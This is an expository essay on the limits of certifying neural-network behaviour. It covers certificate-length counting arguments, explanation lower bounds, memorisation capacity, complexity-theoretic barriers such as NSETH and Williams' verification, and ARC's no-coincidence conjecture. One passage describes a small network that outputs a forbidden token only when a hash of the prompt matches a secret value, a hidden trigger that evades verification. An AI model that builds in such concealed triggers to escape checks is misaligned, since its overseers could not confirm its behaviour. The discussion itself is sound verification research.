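A table with 10% ones takes 47% of its full length to encode, one with 1% ones takes 8%, and one with 0.1% ones takes about 1.1%. The full table of a function of 30 bits has more than a billion bits. If the function outputs 1 on one input in a million, or about 1,074 inputs, writing out those inputs at 30 bits each takes about 32,200 bits. The position in the ordered list takes only about 23,000, because it doesn't record the order in which the inputs are written.

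Allowing errors shortens the certificate further, to about (H(p) − H(ε)) · 2^n bits when ε is below p. The tables with a share p of ones nearly fill a large ball around the all-zeros table. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity* that the number of small balls needed to cover a large one is close to the ratio of their sizes. With 10% ones and 5% errors, the certificate is 18% as long as the table. Once ε reaches p, the certificate needs almost no bits, because "always 0" is accurate enough.

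Suppose the 1s in the 30-bit example mark dangerous behaviour. The rule "always 0" is then right on 99.9999% of inputs but misses every dangerous one. If errors are allowed on 1% of inputs, a certificate for this rule can be almost empty. A claim that dangerous behaviour never occurs allows no errors, so the savings in this section do not apply to it.

A certificate with errors also doesn't determine how complex the real function is. Kozachinskiy and Vereshchagin (2026), in *Maximal Kolmogorov Complexity in a Hamming Ball*, ask how complex a string can become when at most r of its bits change. The answer depends on the string as well as on its complexity. Suppose a table's complexity is 29% of its length and up to 5% of its entries can change. If the table is a random one with 5% ones, its complexity can rise to about 47% of its length. If it comes from an error-correcting code, whose members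 all lie far apart, its complexity can rise to about 57%. So even after a checker confirms that a function agrees with a fairly simple table on 95% of inputs, the function may be about twice as complex as the table.

The opposite question is how simple a string can become with at most r changes. For a particular truth table, the answer is the length of the shortest certificate that is wrong on at most r inputs. Kozachinskiy and Vereshchagin describe the simplest string within r changes as the natural candidate for a denoised version of the original. If a table follows a short rule except for scattered random entries, the certificate gets shorter as the allowed share of errors grows, and its length is close to zero once enough errors are allowed to cover all the scattered entries. A later section covers certificates that state such a rule and list its exceptions.

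### Models with random outputs

A language model usually picks its output at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and a truth table cannot describe the model. For each input x, the model assigns each output y a probability Q(y|x). *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) proves a lower bound on explanations for models of this kind.

They measure performance by log perplexity, −log Q(y|x), where y is the output that the environment actually calls for. It is 0 bits if the model was certain of y and 10 bits if the model gave y a probability of 1/1,024. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can compute the model's probabilities from it to any desired precision. If e is such an explanation of the model's behaviour on input x, and |e| is its length in bits, then

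−log Q(y|x) + |e| + 2 log(|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c.

Here C(y|x) is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints y given x, and c is the same constant for every model, input and output. The main result, which follows from averaging over the inputs and outputs that occur in practice, is that expected log perplexity plus the expected length of a completely faithful explanation is at least the expected conditional complexity of the outputs, up to logarithmic terms.

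The proof builds a program that prints y. A computer can work out the probability of every output from the explanation. A standard method, Shannon–Fano–Elias coding, then assigns each output a codeword of about −log Q(y|x) bits, so likely outputs get short codewords. The program consists of the explanation, the codeword and a fixed decoder, so their total length can't be less than C(y|x). The logarithmic term accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends.

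The error-tolerant count for random tables follows from this inequality. We can treat an entire random table as one output, with complexity close to N. If the model assigns probability 1 − ε to each entry of a guessed table, and a share ε of those entries are wrong, its log perplexity on the true table is H(ε) · N bits. The explanation must then supply the remaining (1 − H(ε)) · N bits, as before.

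The inequality is much weaker when applied to one input at a time, because C(y|x) is never much more than the length of y. For a yes/no answer, the bound is trivial, at most a few bits. For a chat model, the theorem never requires the explanation for a single prompt to be much longer than a single answer. Suzuki and Wang point out that an explanation of the whole model must be at least as long as that for any one input, up to a constant, but this does not raise the bound by much. Treating many inputs as a single input and their outputs as a single output, as in the table example, gives a stronger bound. If the outputs are a memorised random list, the required length grows with the number of inputs until the explanation covers the whole list. It stops growing sooner if the outputs follow a short rule, since the explanation only has to contain that rule.

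Suzuki and Wang explain why they use the complexity of individual outputs instead of two quantities that might seem more natural. One is entropy, the average unpredictability of the output given the input. No model can have an expected log perplexity below the entropy, so an inequality with entropy on the right-hand side would hold even for an explanation of length zero. Entropy can also be far smaller than complexity. If the correct output is always the same incompressible string, the entropy is zero and the complexity is as large as the string. A model must store the string to do well, and a faithful explanation must contain it.

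The other candidate is the complexity of the environment's probability distribution P. An explanation much shorter than this complexity can't describe P exactly, so the model it describes can't have the lowest possible perplexity, but it can come arbitrarily close. To show this, Suzuki and Wang start from a simple distribution and move a tiny amount of probability δ from one output to another of enormous complexity. Anyone with a program for the new distribution could print the complex output by finding where the two distributions differ, so the new distribution must also be very complex. Yet a model that keeps using the simple distribution does almost as well, because its extra loss shrinks with the square of δ. The complexity gap theorem has the same weakness, because complexity confined to a few rare outputs hardly affects average performance.

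The paper calls its result a quadrilemma because a complex environment, good performance, an explanation people can understand and complete faithfulness cannot all hold at once. It uses shortness as a proxy for understandability, since nobody can understand an explanation too long to finish reading. A model's own weights are a completely faithful explanation, but at eight bits each, seven billion weights take up 56 billion bits. At the reading speed Suzuki and Wang estimate, a person reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year and need 14 years to finish.

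How much this limits explanations of real models depends on the complexity of their environments, which nobody can compute. Suzuki and Wang conjecture that no short program handles language well, citing the poor quality of text generation before large models. This evidence is weak because it shows only that nobody had found such a program.

They conclude that explanations should cover only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application, and that AI governance should assume that explanations are incomplete. The theorem covers only complete faithfulness, and they leave measures of partial faithfulness to future work. But an explanation that yields probabilities that only approximate the model's is a completely faithful explanation of a different, simpler model, and the inequality applies to that model. Below a certain length, shortening the explanation must therefore make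 its predictions worse. The inequality gives no bound for an explanation that predicts no outputs and only supports a claim about them, such as that the model never produces a certain string.

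## Networks that have memorised random data

A network's weights are a string of bits, so the counting argument also limits what a network can learn. The limit is strongest for a memorised map, which is a set of input-output pairs that a network reproduces even though no rule links the inputs to the outputs.

### Counting networks by their weights

Fix the arrangement of units and connections, and let the network have W weights of b bits each. There are 2^(Wb) ways to set the weights, so the network can compute at most 2^(Wb) functions. Now take m inputs and give each of them one of k labels. There are k^m possible lists of labels, so a network that can fit every list needs

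W · b ≥ m · log k,

with logarithms to base 2 as before. If Wb falls short of this by c bits, the network can fit at most one list in 2^c.

For example, a network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each has 16,000 bits in total, so it cannot fit most lists of yes/no labels for appreciably more than 16,000 inputs. With ten possible labels, each label takes 3.32 bits and the limit drops to about 4,800 inputs.

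A network that has memorised a randomly drawn list is therefore almost certainly at least as large, in bits, as the list. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, make the same point about a lookup table, which removes all uncertainty about the labels but is as long as the information it supplies. The m inputs are usually a tiny part of the network's full truth table, and the bound doesn't depend on what the network does on the other inputs.

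If the connections can vary too, the network's description must also specify which two units each weight connects. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) allows 2 log U bits per weight for this in a network of U units. A circuit's description similarly has to identify the sources of each gate's inputs.

A network may also spread its probability over several labels for some examples. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures memorisation as the sum of log k + log p over all examples, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. An example adds log k bits if p = 1 and nothing if p = 1/k, which is a uniform guess. For nearly all lists, the total can't exceed Wb by more than a few bits, by the coding argument behind Suzuki and Wang's inequality.

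### Cover's theorem

Mathematicians often treat weights as real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, so the bound above becomes useless. Thomas Cover's function-counting theorem (1965) gives a finite count for the simplest network, a single threshold unit, or perceptron. The unit multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds the products and outputs 1 if the sum is positive and 0 if it is negative. The theorem already appears in Cover's report *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964), which traces the proof to the geometer Ludwig Schläfli.

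Let C(m, d) be the number of ways in which such a unit can label m given points. The points must be in general position, which means that no d of them are linearly dependent. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding one point at a time. Each labelling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when some choice of weights produces the old labels and gives the new point a sum of zero, because a tiny change in the weights can then tip the sum either way. Requiring that sum to be zero uses up one degree of freedom, so the number of labellings that extend in both ways is C(m, d − 1). This gives

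C(m + 1, d) = C(m, d) + C(m, d − 1).

A single point can get either label, so C(1, d) = 2, and repeated use of the rule gives

C(m, d) = 2 · [(m−1 choose 0) + (m−1 choose 1) + … + (m−1 choose d−1)].

With two weights and four points, the formula gives 2 · (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 labellings. If we plot the two weights as coordinates on a plane, each point defines a line through the origin where its sum is zero. Four such lines cut the plane into eight sectors, and each sector produces one labelling.

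Dividing C(m, d) by 2^m gives the probability that m − 1 tosses of a fair coin produce at most d − 1 heads. When m is at most d, this probability is 1, so the unit can fit any labels. When m = 2d, there are 2d − 1 tosses, and the probability is one half by symmetry. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) defines the unit's capacity as this halfway point. Cover also showed that if you keep adding randomly labelled points until the unit can no longer fit them, it fits 2d points on average. A perceptron can therefore memorise about two random labels per weight.

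The share of labellings a unit can produce falls abruptly as the number of points grows. A unit with 100 weights can produce more than 99.99% of the labellings of 150 points, half of those of 200 points and fewer than 0.1% of those of 250 points.

Real data often violate the assumption of general position. In *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) extend the theorem to data made up of low-dimensional pieces. They find that the capacity is twice the smallest number of dimensions that any piece spans. If images of 784 pixels all lie in one 20-dimensional subspace, a unit with 784 weights has a capacity of about 40 random labels instead of 1,568.

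Making a perceptron's weights more precise soon stops increasing the number of labellings it can produce. With 100 real weights, it can produce only about 2^800 of the 2^10,000 possible labellings of 10,000 points. About 800 bits, or eight per weight, are therefore enough to specify which labelling it produces, however many digits the weights have.

### Fewer weights with more digits

Deep networks can make much better use of weights with many bits. Vardi and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with roughly √m weights can memorise any labels for m points, as long as the points are not too close together. Their construction has three stages.

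1. The network projects every input onto a line, scaled so that any two of the m points are at least 2 apart. Rounding a point's position down to a whole number then still identifies the point.
2. The points are now in order along the line, and the construction divides them into about √(m log m) groups of √(m / log m) points. Each group gets two very large whole numbers, which the network stores in its weights. One contains the rounded positions of all the points in the group, written one after another in binary, and the other contains their labels. When an input arrives, the network finds its group and passes on the two numbers.
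3. A chain of layers reads the positions off the first number, a few bits at a time. When one of them matches the input, the network reads the corresponding label from the second number and outputs it.

With a million points and yes/no labels, there are about 4,472 groups of 224 points. The second number in each group has 224 bits, one for each label, so together these numbers are the list of a million labels. The first number has nearly 10,000 bits, because it stores the position of each point in the group, and a position takes at least 44 bits in this construction. Neither number fits in an ordinary 32-bit weight. The network has far fewer weights than there are labels, but storing it takes more bits than storing the list of labels.

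Vardi and colleagues also use the counting argument to prove that a network with m^(1−ε) weights needs about m^ε bits per weight to memorise m labels. A variant of their construction achieves this trade-off up to logarithmic factors, for any ε up to 1/2. Ignoring those factors, a million yes/no labels fit into 31,250 weights of 32 bits or 1,000 weights of 1,000 bits. A hundred weights of 10,000 bits would be too few, because a ReLU network with W real weights can produce every labelling of at most about W² points, however precise the weights are. With about L layers, their construction needs roughly m/L weights.

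The √m result depends on the assumption about distances, because Eduardo Sontag proved in 1997 that memorising arbitrary distinct points takes at least (m − 1)/2 parameters. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024), which cites Sontag's proof, extends the √m result to transformers that output one label per input sequence, with a single attention layer that only takes averages. These networks take up about m bits in total, again up to logarithmic factors. No design could use far fewer, because m inputs can be labelled yes or no in 2^m ways. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) uses the construction by Vardi and colleagues within a larger network, whose weights again need about √m bits each.

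Vardi and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training can find such compact solutions. If each weight has only a few bits, the number of weights must grow in proportion to the list's length. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) proves such a bound for transformers that use all their weights on every input.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained one-layer transformers on random facts, each of which links a subject and a relation to an object. Their largest dataset has 49,920 facts with 16,640 possible objects, or about 700,000 bits. The smallest network that learned all of it had about 321,000 weights, so it stored about 2.2 bits per weight, close to the values that other experiments have found. About 99% of these weights are in the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every entity and relation. The other 4,617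 weights are too few to hold all the facts, because each would have to store about 152 bits, nearly five times as many as a 32-bit weight has.

Basareh and colleagues conclude that the number of facts a transformer can memorise grows exponentially with its width (the length of each row in the embedding table). But in their main experiments, a larger dataset also has more entities, and each new entity adds a row of weights to the table. The exponential growth therefore doesn't mean the network stores exponentially more bits per weight.

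### The cost of proving memorised accuracy

Suppose the claim is that a network gives the right answer on all m entries of a random list, and that the claim includes the inputs, the labels and the weights. The certificate can be empty because the checker can run the network on the list itself, so what matters is how much computation the check takes.

A deterministic checker has to read every label to confirm that the network is right on the whole list, even though it can also read the weights. The reason is the same as for unqueried inputs earlier. If the checker skipped a label, changing that label would make the claim false, and the checker would still accept it. To confirm the weaker claim that the network is right on at least a share p of the list, the checker must read at least pm of the m labels.

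The exhaustive check takes much more computation than reading the labels, because it runs the network once for each entry. If each run, called a forward pass, uses every weight once, the check takes about m · W multiplications. With a fixed number of bits per weight, W must grow in proportion to m, so the number of multiplications grows at least as fast as m². Reading the labels takes only about m steps.

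There may be a better method that takes an amount of computation between these two. The checker can't skip entries, and random labels have no pattern that would let it handle many at once. But the counting argument doesn't imply that it must run a full forward pass on each entry.

A general proof can make the networks of Vardi and colleagues much faster to check. In the exhaustive check, each pass goes through about √m layers and handles numbers of about √m bits. This takes about m bit operations per pass, or m² for the whole list of m entries. But a mathematician can prove once that every network built this way outputs the labels stored in its large numbers. The checker then only has to confirm that the weights have the required form, project each input onto the line, and compare the stored positions and labels with the list. This takes about m steps, up to logarithmic factors and the time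 needed to read the inputs. For a million entries, the number of operations drops from around 10^12 to a small multiple of 10^6 for each number in an input.

This saving depends on knowing where the network stores its labels, which training does not guarantee. A checker for a trained network would therefore need a certificate explaining how the network looks up its answers, and that explanation might be long or might not exist.

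A mixture-of-experts network contains many subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few of them on each input, so each pass takes less computation. *Mixture of Parrots* gives a construction with K experts that memorises m items using about m + K weights in total, of which only about m/K + K are active on any input. With a million items and 1,000 experts, a pass uses about 2,000 weights instead of a million, ignoring logarithmic factors. The whole network is still as large as the counting bound requires.

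A checker can also run many inputs together. Each layer then multiplies two large matrices, and some algorithms do this with fewer operations than running the inputs one by one. Probabilistic proofs, which the next section covers, further reduce the work per entry but allow a small chance of error.

### Random labels on CIFAR-10

The best-known demonstration that ordinary networks can memorise random labels comes from Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They gave random labels to all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. Each label carries log₂ 10 bits, so the list contains about 166,000 bits.

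They then trained several standard networks on these labels without changing the training settings. The results were as follows.

| Network | Weights | Accuracy on random training labels | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 10.61% |

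The Inception network trained on random labels did no better than guessing on the test images. The same network reached 85.75% when trained on the true labels, again without any of the usual measures against overfitting. Random labels slowed training by only a small constant factor. The networks also fitted the training set when Zhang and colleagues replaced the images with random noise.

These results are well within the counting bound. At 32 bits per weight, the Inception network has about 53 million bits, more than 300 times as many as the labels. The network with one hidden layer got about 330 labels wrong. Listing the corrections would take about 3,900 bits, so its weights must account for the remaining bits in the labels, roughly 162,000.

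Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2m + d weights can fit any labels on m distinct inputs of d numbers each. For 50,000 images, cropped to 28 pixels on a side with three colour values per pixel, this is about 102,000 weights. The networks in the experiment had more than ten times as many, so their success doesn't show how much they could have memorised.

A larger experiment on ImageNet, with about 1.28 million images and 1,000 classes, came closer to testing such limits. A larger Inception network reached 95.2% accuracy on random labels. Allowing for its errors, it had memorised almost 12 million bits.

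Measuring accuracy on the training set is an exhaustive check, apart from rounding errors in the arithmetic. For the network with three hidden layers, it takes 50,000 passes and about 87 billion multiplications. This is little enough computation that a more compact proof would not save an auditor much.

The experiment most influenced theories of generalisation, which try to explain why networks do well on inputs they have not seen. Several standard theories bound the test error using a measure of the network's flexibility, such as how well it can fit random labels. Such a bound is useless for a network that can fit random labels perfectly, even when the network does generalise after training on true labels. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, who co-wrote the paper, later concluded in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) that because training succeeds even when there is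 nothing general to learn, proving that it converges may not help to explain generalisation.

Later work has looked for the difference in the function a network learns rather than in its size. DeMoss and colleagues trained small networks on arithmetic tasks and estimated the networks' complexity by compressing their weights after removing detail that hardly affected performance. The estimate rose while the networks memorised their training examples. With suitable training methods, it fell when they learned the arithmetic rule. The number of weights therefore sets only an upper limit on the complexity of a network's function.

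### Labels that only look random

The counting argument applies to most lists, but a particular list may be an exception even if it looks random. A pseudorandom generator is a program that expands a short string, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. With a 128-bit seed, a given generator can produce at most 2^128 lists of CIFAR-10 labels, out of about 2^166,096 possible lists. A truly random list has practically no chance of being among them. But a list that came from the generator can be described briefly by giving the program, the seed and the order of the images.

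Computer experiments commonly draw their random labels from pseudorandom generators. If Zhang and colleagues did so, we cannot conclude that any description of their labels must take 166,000 bits, or infer from the labels alone that a network reproducing them must be that large. A much smaller network could in principle compute the generator's output from the seed, if it could work out each image's place in the order.

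*Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2026) shows how to turn programs in a simple language into ReLU networks. Such a network may be very large because it has a separate copy of the same units for every step of a loop, but its weights repeat, so they have a short description. One example in the paper labels whole numbers up to M by whether they are prime. The labels look irregular, but the network's description grows only in proportion to log M.

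They also use counting to prove that a network with a short description is probably accurate on new inputs if it fits enough random examples. A network that is wrong on at least a share ε of all inputs fits n randomly chosen examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. The number of networks with descriptions of at most s bits is at most exponential in s, so once n is well above s/ε, probably none of the inaccurate ones fits all the examples. Of the networks that fit the primality data, the one with the shortest description is therefore probably accurate on other numbers too. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training finds this network.

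Training will probably not find the short description of labels that come from a secure generator. Suppose a fast training procedure could often fit these labels with a network too small to hold a random list. The procedure would almost always fail on truly random labels, so anyone could tell the two kinds apart by running it and checking whether it succeeded. A generator is secure only if no fast test can do this. In practice, then, a network trained on the generator's labels must be as large as one trained on random labels, even though a much smaller network could fit them.

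Weaker sources of apparent randomness fail such tests. *McCulloch-Pitts brains and pseudorandom functions* (2016) uses Cover's count to detect labels that come from a single threshold unit with n inputs. The test checks whether any threshold unit could have produced the labels of somewhat more than 2n random points. For a random function the answer is almost always no, so a positive result indicates a threshold unit. But no test can recognise every kind of hidden structure, because no program can decide in general whether a string is random.

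A known seed also gives the checker less to read, because the claim can be "the network outputs the labels generated from this seed". This is short even for a million inputs if a rule generates the inputs too. The argument about changing an unread label no longer applies, because the claim contains no list of labels. If the network computes the generator, a short proof might follow its steps. If it has memorised the generator's output instead, the seed doesn't show how the weights produce the labels, and the checker may still have to go through the entries one by one.

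## Networks much smaller than their truth tables

A network that has memorised a random list must be about as large as the list, but a language model has far fewer weights than its truth table has entries. A model with a billion weights and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the words and word fragments it reads and writes) has 50,000^1,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, or about 10^4,699. Listing the model's top choice of next token for each prompt would take about 10^4,700 bits. At 16 bits each, the weights take up 16 billion bits, and together with a short program for running the network they determine every entry. This function therefore has a description about 10^4,690 times shorter than its truth table.

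### Where counting stops

For almost every function on these prompts, a certificate that determines the whole truth table must be nearly 10^4,700 bits long. A model with a billion weights cannot compute any function that needs such a long certificate, because its weights would be a shorter one.

The theorem concerns a function drawn at random from all functions, while a trained network's function comes from the tiny set that its weights can express. So even though almost no function on so many inputs has a short certificate, it doesn't follow that the network can't have one. Shrisha Rao makes this common mistake in an argument about AI regulation, by moving from random functions to capable systems in general.

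Counting gives no lower bound for a simple claim such as "the model never outputs this token". A checker that reads the weights can run the network on every prompt, so the empty certificate works for every network that satisfies the claim. K therefore equals M in the earlier formula log2(M/K), and the bound is zero. The check would never finish, but the counting argument doesn't depend on running time. Any lower bound for a checker that reads the weights must therefore come from a limit on how long the checker may run.

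A small network isn't always quick to check either. Suppose the claim is that a small network never outputs a particular token. If the network adds a constant to the token's score that is so negative that nothing else in the network can make up for it, the checker can confirm the claim from the last layer alone. But another small network might compute a cryptographic hash, a scrambling function that nobody knows how to reverse, of the first 200 bits of the prompt, and output the token only if the 256-bit result equals a fixed value that somebody chose at random. The chance that any of the 2^200 possible beginnings gives this value is about 2^(−56), so the token almost certainly never appears. Yet nobody knows a way to prove this that is much faster than trying all 2^200.

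### Short certificates for every true claim

Whether all true claims of this kind have short certificates is a standard question in complexity theory. Deciding whether a circuit ever outputs 1 is in NP, because an input that makes it output 1 is a short proof. Deciding whether it never outputs 1 is in coNP, and is among the hardest problems in that class. A ReLU network can imitate any circuit with about one unit per gate, because ReLU(x + y − 1) computes AND on bits and 1 − x computes NOT. Deciding whether a network never outputs 1 is therefore as hard as deciding the same for a circuit.

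If every true claim that a network never produces a given output had a certificate of length polynomial in the network's size, and a sound checker could verify it in polynomial time, then NP would equal coNP. Most researchers doubt that they are equal. If they differ, then for every sound polynomial-time checker, infinitely many true claims have no short certificate that the checker accepts. This result would not identify the networks involved, which might look nothing like the ones people train.

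Whether NP and coNP differ is still an open question. A proof that they do would also prove that P and NP differ, since P = NP would make all three classes the same. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 28 November 2026) reported speculation about unpublished results, but nobody had published a solution to P versus NP by then.

Some never claims have short certificates even when the input space is huge. Consider a circuit that reads two numbers between 2 and N − 1 and outputs 1 if their product is N. For a 512-bit N there are about 2^1,024 pairs. The circuit never outputs 1 exactly when N is prime, and Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime has a short proof of primality. A checker that recognises the multiplication circuit only has to verify that proof. Since 2002 there has also been a fast primality test that needs no certificate.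 There is no comparable theory that provides a short certificate for the hash network.

### Beating exhaustive search on small formulas

Certificates could also be exponentially long and still be much better than an exhaustive check. In 2015, Marco Carmosino and colleagues proposed the nondeterministic strong exponential time hypothesis (NSETH), which conjectured that this is impossible even for very simple formulas. It concerns k-DNF formulas, which are ORs of terms, each an AND of at most k variables or their negations. For example, "x, or (not x and y), or (not x and not y)" is a 2-DNF. It is also a tautology, meaning that it outputs 1 on every input.

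*Why we couldn't prove SETH hardness of the Closest Vector Problem* (2022) states the hypothesis that for every ε > 0 there is a k for which no deterministic checker can confirm all k-DNF tautologies on n variables within 2^(n(1−ε)) steps, whatever certificates it gets. An exhaustive check takes about 2^n steps, so the hypothesis implies that no proof system can reduce the exponent by more than a negligible fraction in the worst case.

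NSETH is false. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a deterministic algorithm that counts the satisfying assignments of a k-CNF in subexponential time. A k-DNF is a tautology exactly when its negation, a k-CNF, has no satisfying assignments, so the algorithm can check tautologies without a certificate. Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), published a day later and formalised in Lean, gives another such algorithm for k = 3. Both results refute the older exponential time hypothesis, which *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes as the claim that solving satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case.

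OpenAI's algorithm has no practical effect on certification so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the algorithm tries every assignment on any formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number far larger than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

The refutation also doesn't carry over directly to networks. *Fine-grained quantum computational supremacy* (2019) notes that NSETH is usually about k-CNFs, and prefers a conjecture about all polynomial-size circuits as safer because it covers the most general case. The standard way to turn a circuit into a k-CNF adds one variable per gate. The language model above takes about 15,600 bits of input, but running it on 1,000 tokens takes at least 10^12 multiplications, so the formula would have more than 10^12 variables. An algorithm whose running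 time is subexponential in the number of variables can still be far slower than trying all 2^15,600 prompts. The new algorithms therefore leave open whether deterministic certificates can substantially beat 2^n for general circuits.

NSETH is now known to be false, and this yields a new lower bound for circuits. *Computations with polynomial evaluation oracle* (2023) cites a theorem by Carmosino and colleagues that if NSETH is false, series-parallel circuits need more than any fixed multiple of n gates for some function in E^NP. The wiring of these circuits has a restricted form, and E^NP is a class of functions computable in exponential time with help from an NP solver.

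### A checker that tosses coins

Exhaustive checks take much less computation if the checker may use randomness and accept a tiny chance of error. *Strong ETH Breaks With Merlin and Arthur* (Williams, 2016) shows how to verify a circuit's outputs on K inputs without running the circuit K times. The circuit may only add and multiply in a finite field, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime.

Take the circuit C(x, y) = x · y, modulo 1,009, and the inputs (1, 3) and (2, 5). The method works as follows.

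1. Label the two inputs t = 0 and t = 1, and find polynomials that pass through their coordinates. Here 1 + t gives the first coordinates, 1 and 2, and 3 + 2t gives the second, 3 and 5.
2. Feed these polynomials into the circuit. The result is (1 + t)(3 + 2t) = 3 + 5t + 2t², which equals 3 at t = 0 and 10 at t = 1, the circuit's outputs on the two inputs. The certificate consists of the coefficients 3, 5 and 2.
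3. The checker picks a random value of t, say 7. The certificate gives 3 + 35 + 98 = 136. The checker then runs the circuit once on the coordinates at t = 7, which are 8 and 17, and also gets 136, so it accepts.

A false certificate, such as 3 + 5t + 3t², gives the wrong output 11 for the second input. At t = 7 it equals 185, and the checker rejects it. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree on at most two of the 1,009 possible values of t, so a false certificate almost always fails. A large enough field makes the chance of error as small as desired. The checker must choose t at random after the certificate is fixed, because anyone who knew that t would be 7 could write a false polynomial that passes.

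Suppose a circuit with s gates and n input variables computes a polynomial of degree d, and we want its outputs on K inputs. The certificate takes about K · d bits, and checking it takes about K · max(d, n) + s steps, up to logarithmic factors. Running the circuit on every input would take K · s steps. With a million inputs, 100 million gates, and n and d both equal to 1,000, checking the certificate reduces the number of steps from 10^14 to about 10^9.

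Williams also uses this to count exactly how many of the 2^n inputs make a yes/no circuit output 1. A larger circuit takes a setting of the first half of the input bits and adds up the original circuit's outputs over all settings of the second half. It has about 2^(n/2) · s gates and only 2^(n/2) possible inputs, so the certificate's length and the number of steps to check it are both about 2^(n/2), ignoring smaller factors. For 40 input bits, this is about a million instead of a trillion. A count of zero settles a never claim. The count can also settle a share claim if a small circuit can compute the right answers and output 1 wherever the network differs from them.

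A longer certificate can take less time to check. With n input bits, a certificate of about 2^ℓ bits, where ℓ is at most n/2, takes about 2^(n−ℓ) steps to check. For 40 input bits, a thousand-bit certificate would still require about a billion steps. Certificates and checks can both be much shorter if the checker can question the prover over many rounds, but then the prover needs enormous computing power to answer, and no fixed string can serve as the certificate.

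This theorem refuted a conjecture by Carmosino and colleagues that coin tosses would not help a checker beat 2^n even on k-CNFs. It still covers many circuits that the algorithms of October 2026 do not, but it requires the circuit's depth, the length of its longest chain of gates, to be small compared with n. The certificate grows with the degree, and each multiplication can double the degree, so a circuit with a chain of D gates can have degree 2^D. For the language model's 15,600 input bits, even the square root of the number of steps in an exhaustive check is about 2^7,800.

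Nobody knows how to remove the randomness without making the checker much slower. The checker's task amounts to deciding whether two polynomials in one variable are equal. For polynomials of degree N, this takes about N steps with randomness, but about N² with the deterministic method. Williams proves that lowering the exponent below 2, even with the help of a certificate, would give deterministic certificates that improve substantially on 2^n for all circuits whose depth is small compared with n.

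### The no-coincidence conjecture

The slightly unsound checker in ARC's conjecture tosses no coins. The idea behind the conjecture comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. ARC turned this into a statement about reversible circuits C on 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time checker V, which reads C and a string π, such that:

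- for every C with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

ARC suggests generating a random circuit in n² layers. Each layer divides the 3n bits into random groups of three and applies a random reversible gate to each group. If the result behaves like a random permutation of all 3n-bit strings, the probability that it has property P is about e^(−2^n). For n = 30 this is about 2^(−1.5 billion), and there are fewer than 2^830,000 such circuits, so chance alone should not produce property P in any of them. Some circuits do have it, for obvious reasons in the case of the circuit that negates every bit. The conjecture is that for every circuit with property P, there is a short explanation of why it has it.

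The assumption that random reversible circuits behave like random permutations is a conjecture, though there is evidence for it. *Pseudorandom Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits* (He and O'Donnell, 2024) proves that for any k inputs, a deep enough random circuit of a similar kind gives outputs that are almost independent. With k = 2 and a close enough approximation, Chebyshev's inequality implies that at most about one circuit in 2^n has property P by chance. This bound is much weaker than e^(−2^n), but it still makes the property very rare.

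The property's rarity also settles an ambiguity in the conjecture's statement. A checker can't reject all random circuits, because a few have the property and it must accept those. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* therefore counts only the random circuits that lack the property. Jacob Hilton of ARC replied that this is equivalent to counting all random circuits if the share with the property tends to zero. The paper also proves that, under an additional assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

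If the checker had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Given any circuit A with n input bits and one output, we can build a reversible circuit that reads three n-bit blocks, x, y and z. It leaves all three unchanged if A(x) = 1, and flips every bit of z if A(x) = 0. If the input ends in n zeros, so that z = 0, the output also ends in n zeros exactly when A(x) = 1. The new circuit therefore has property P exactly when A never outputs 1. (ARC's footnote mistakenly has "satisfiable" in place of "unsatisfiable".) A fully sound checker for P would provide a short certificate for every true claim that a circuit never outputs 1.

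ARC first tried a simpler version, about circuits that output 1 on every input. It failed for two reasons. Many natural kinds of random circuit mostly compute constant functions, so it isn't surprising when one always outputs 1. And if random circuits did behave like random functions, a checker could distinguish them from circuits that always output 1 by running them on a few inputs, without any certificate. The final version avoids this second problem because violations occur on only about one in 2^n of the relevant inputs, which is too rare to find by sampling.

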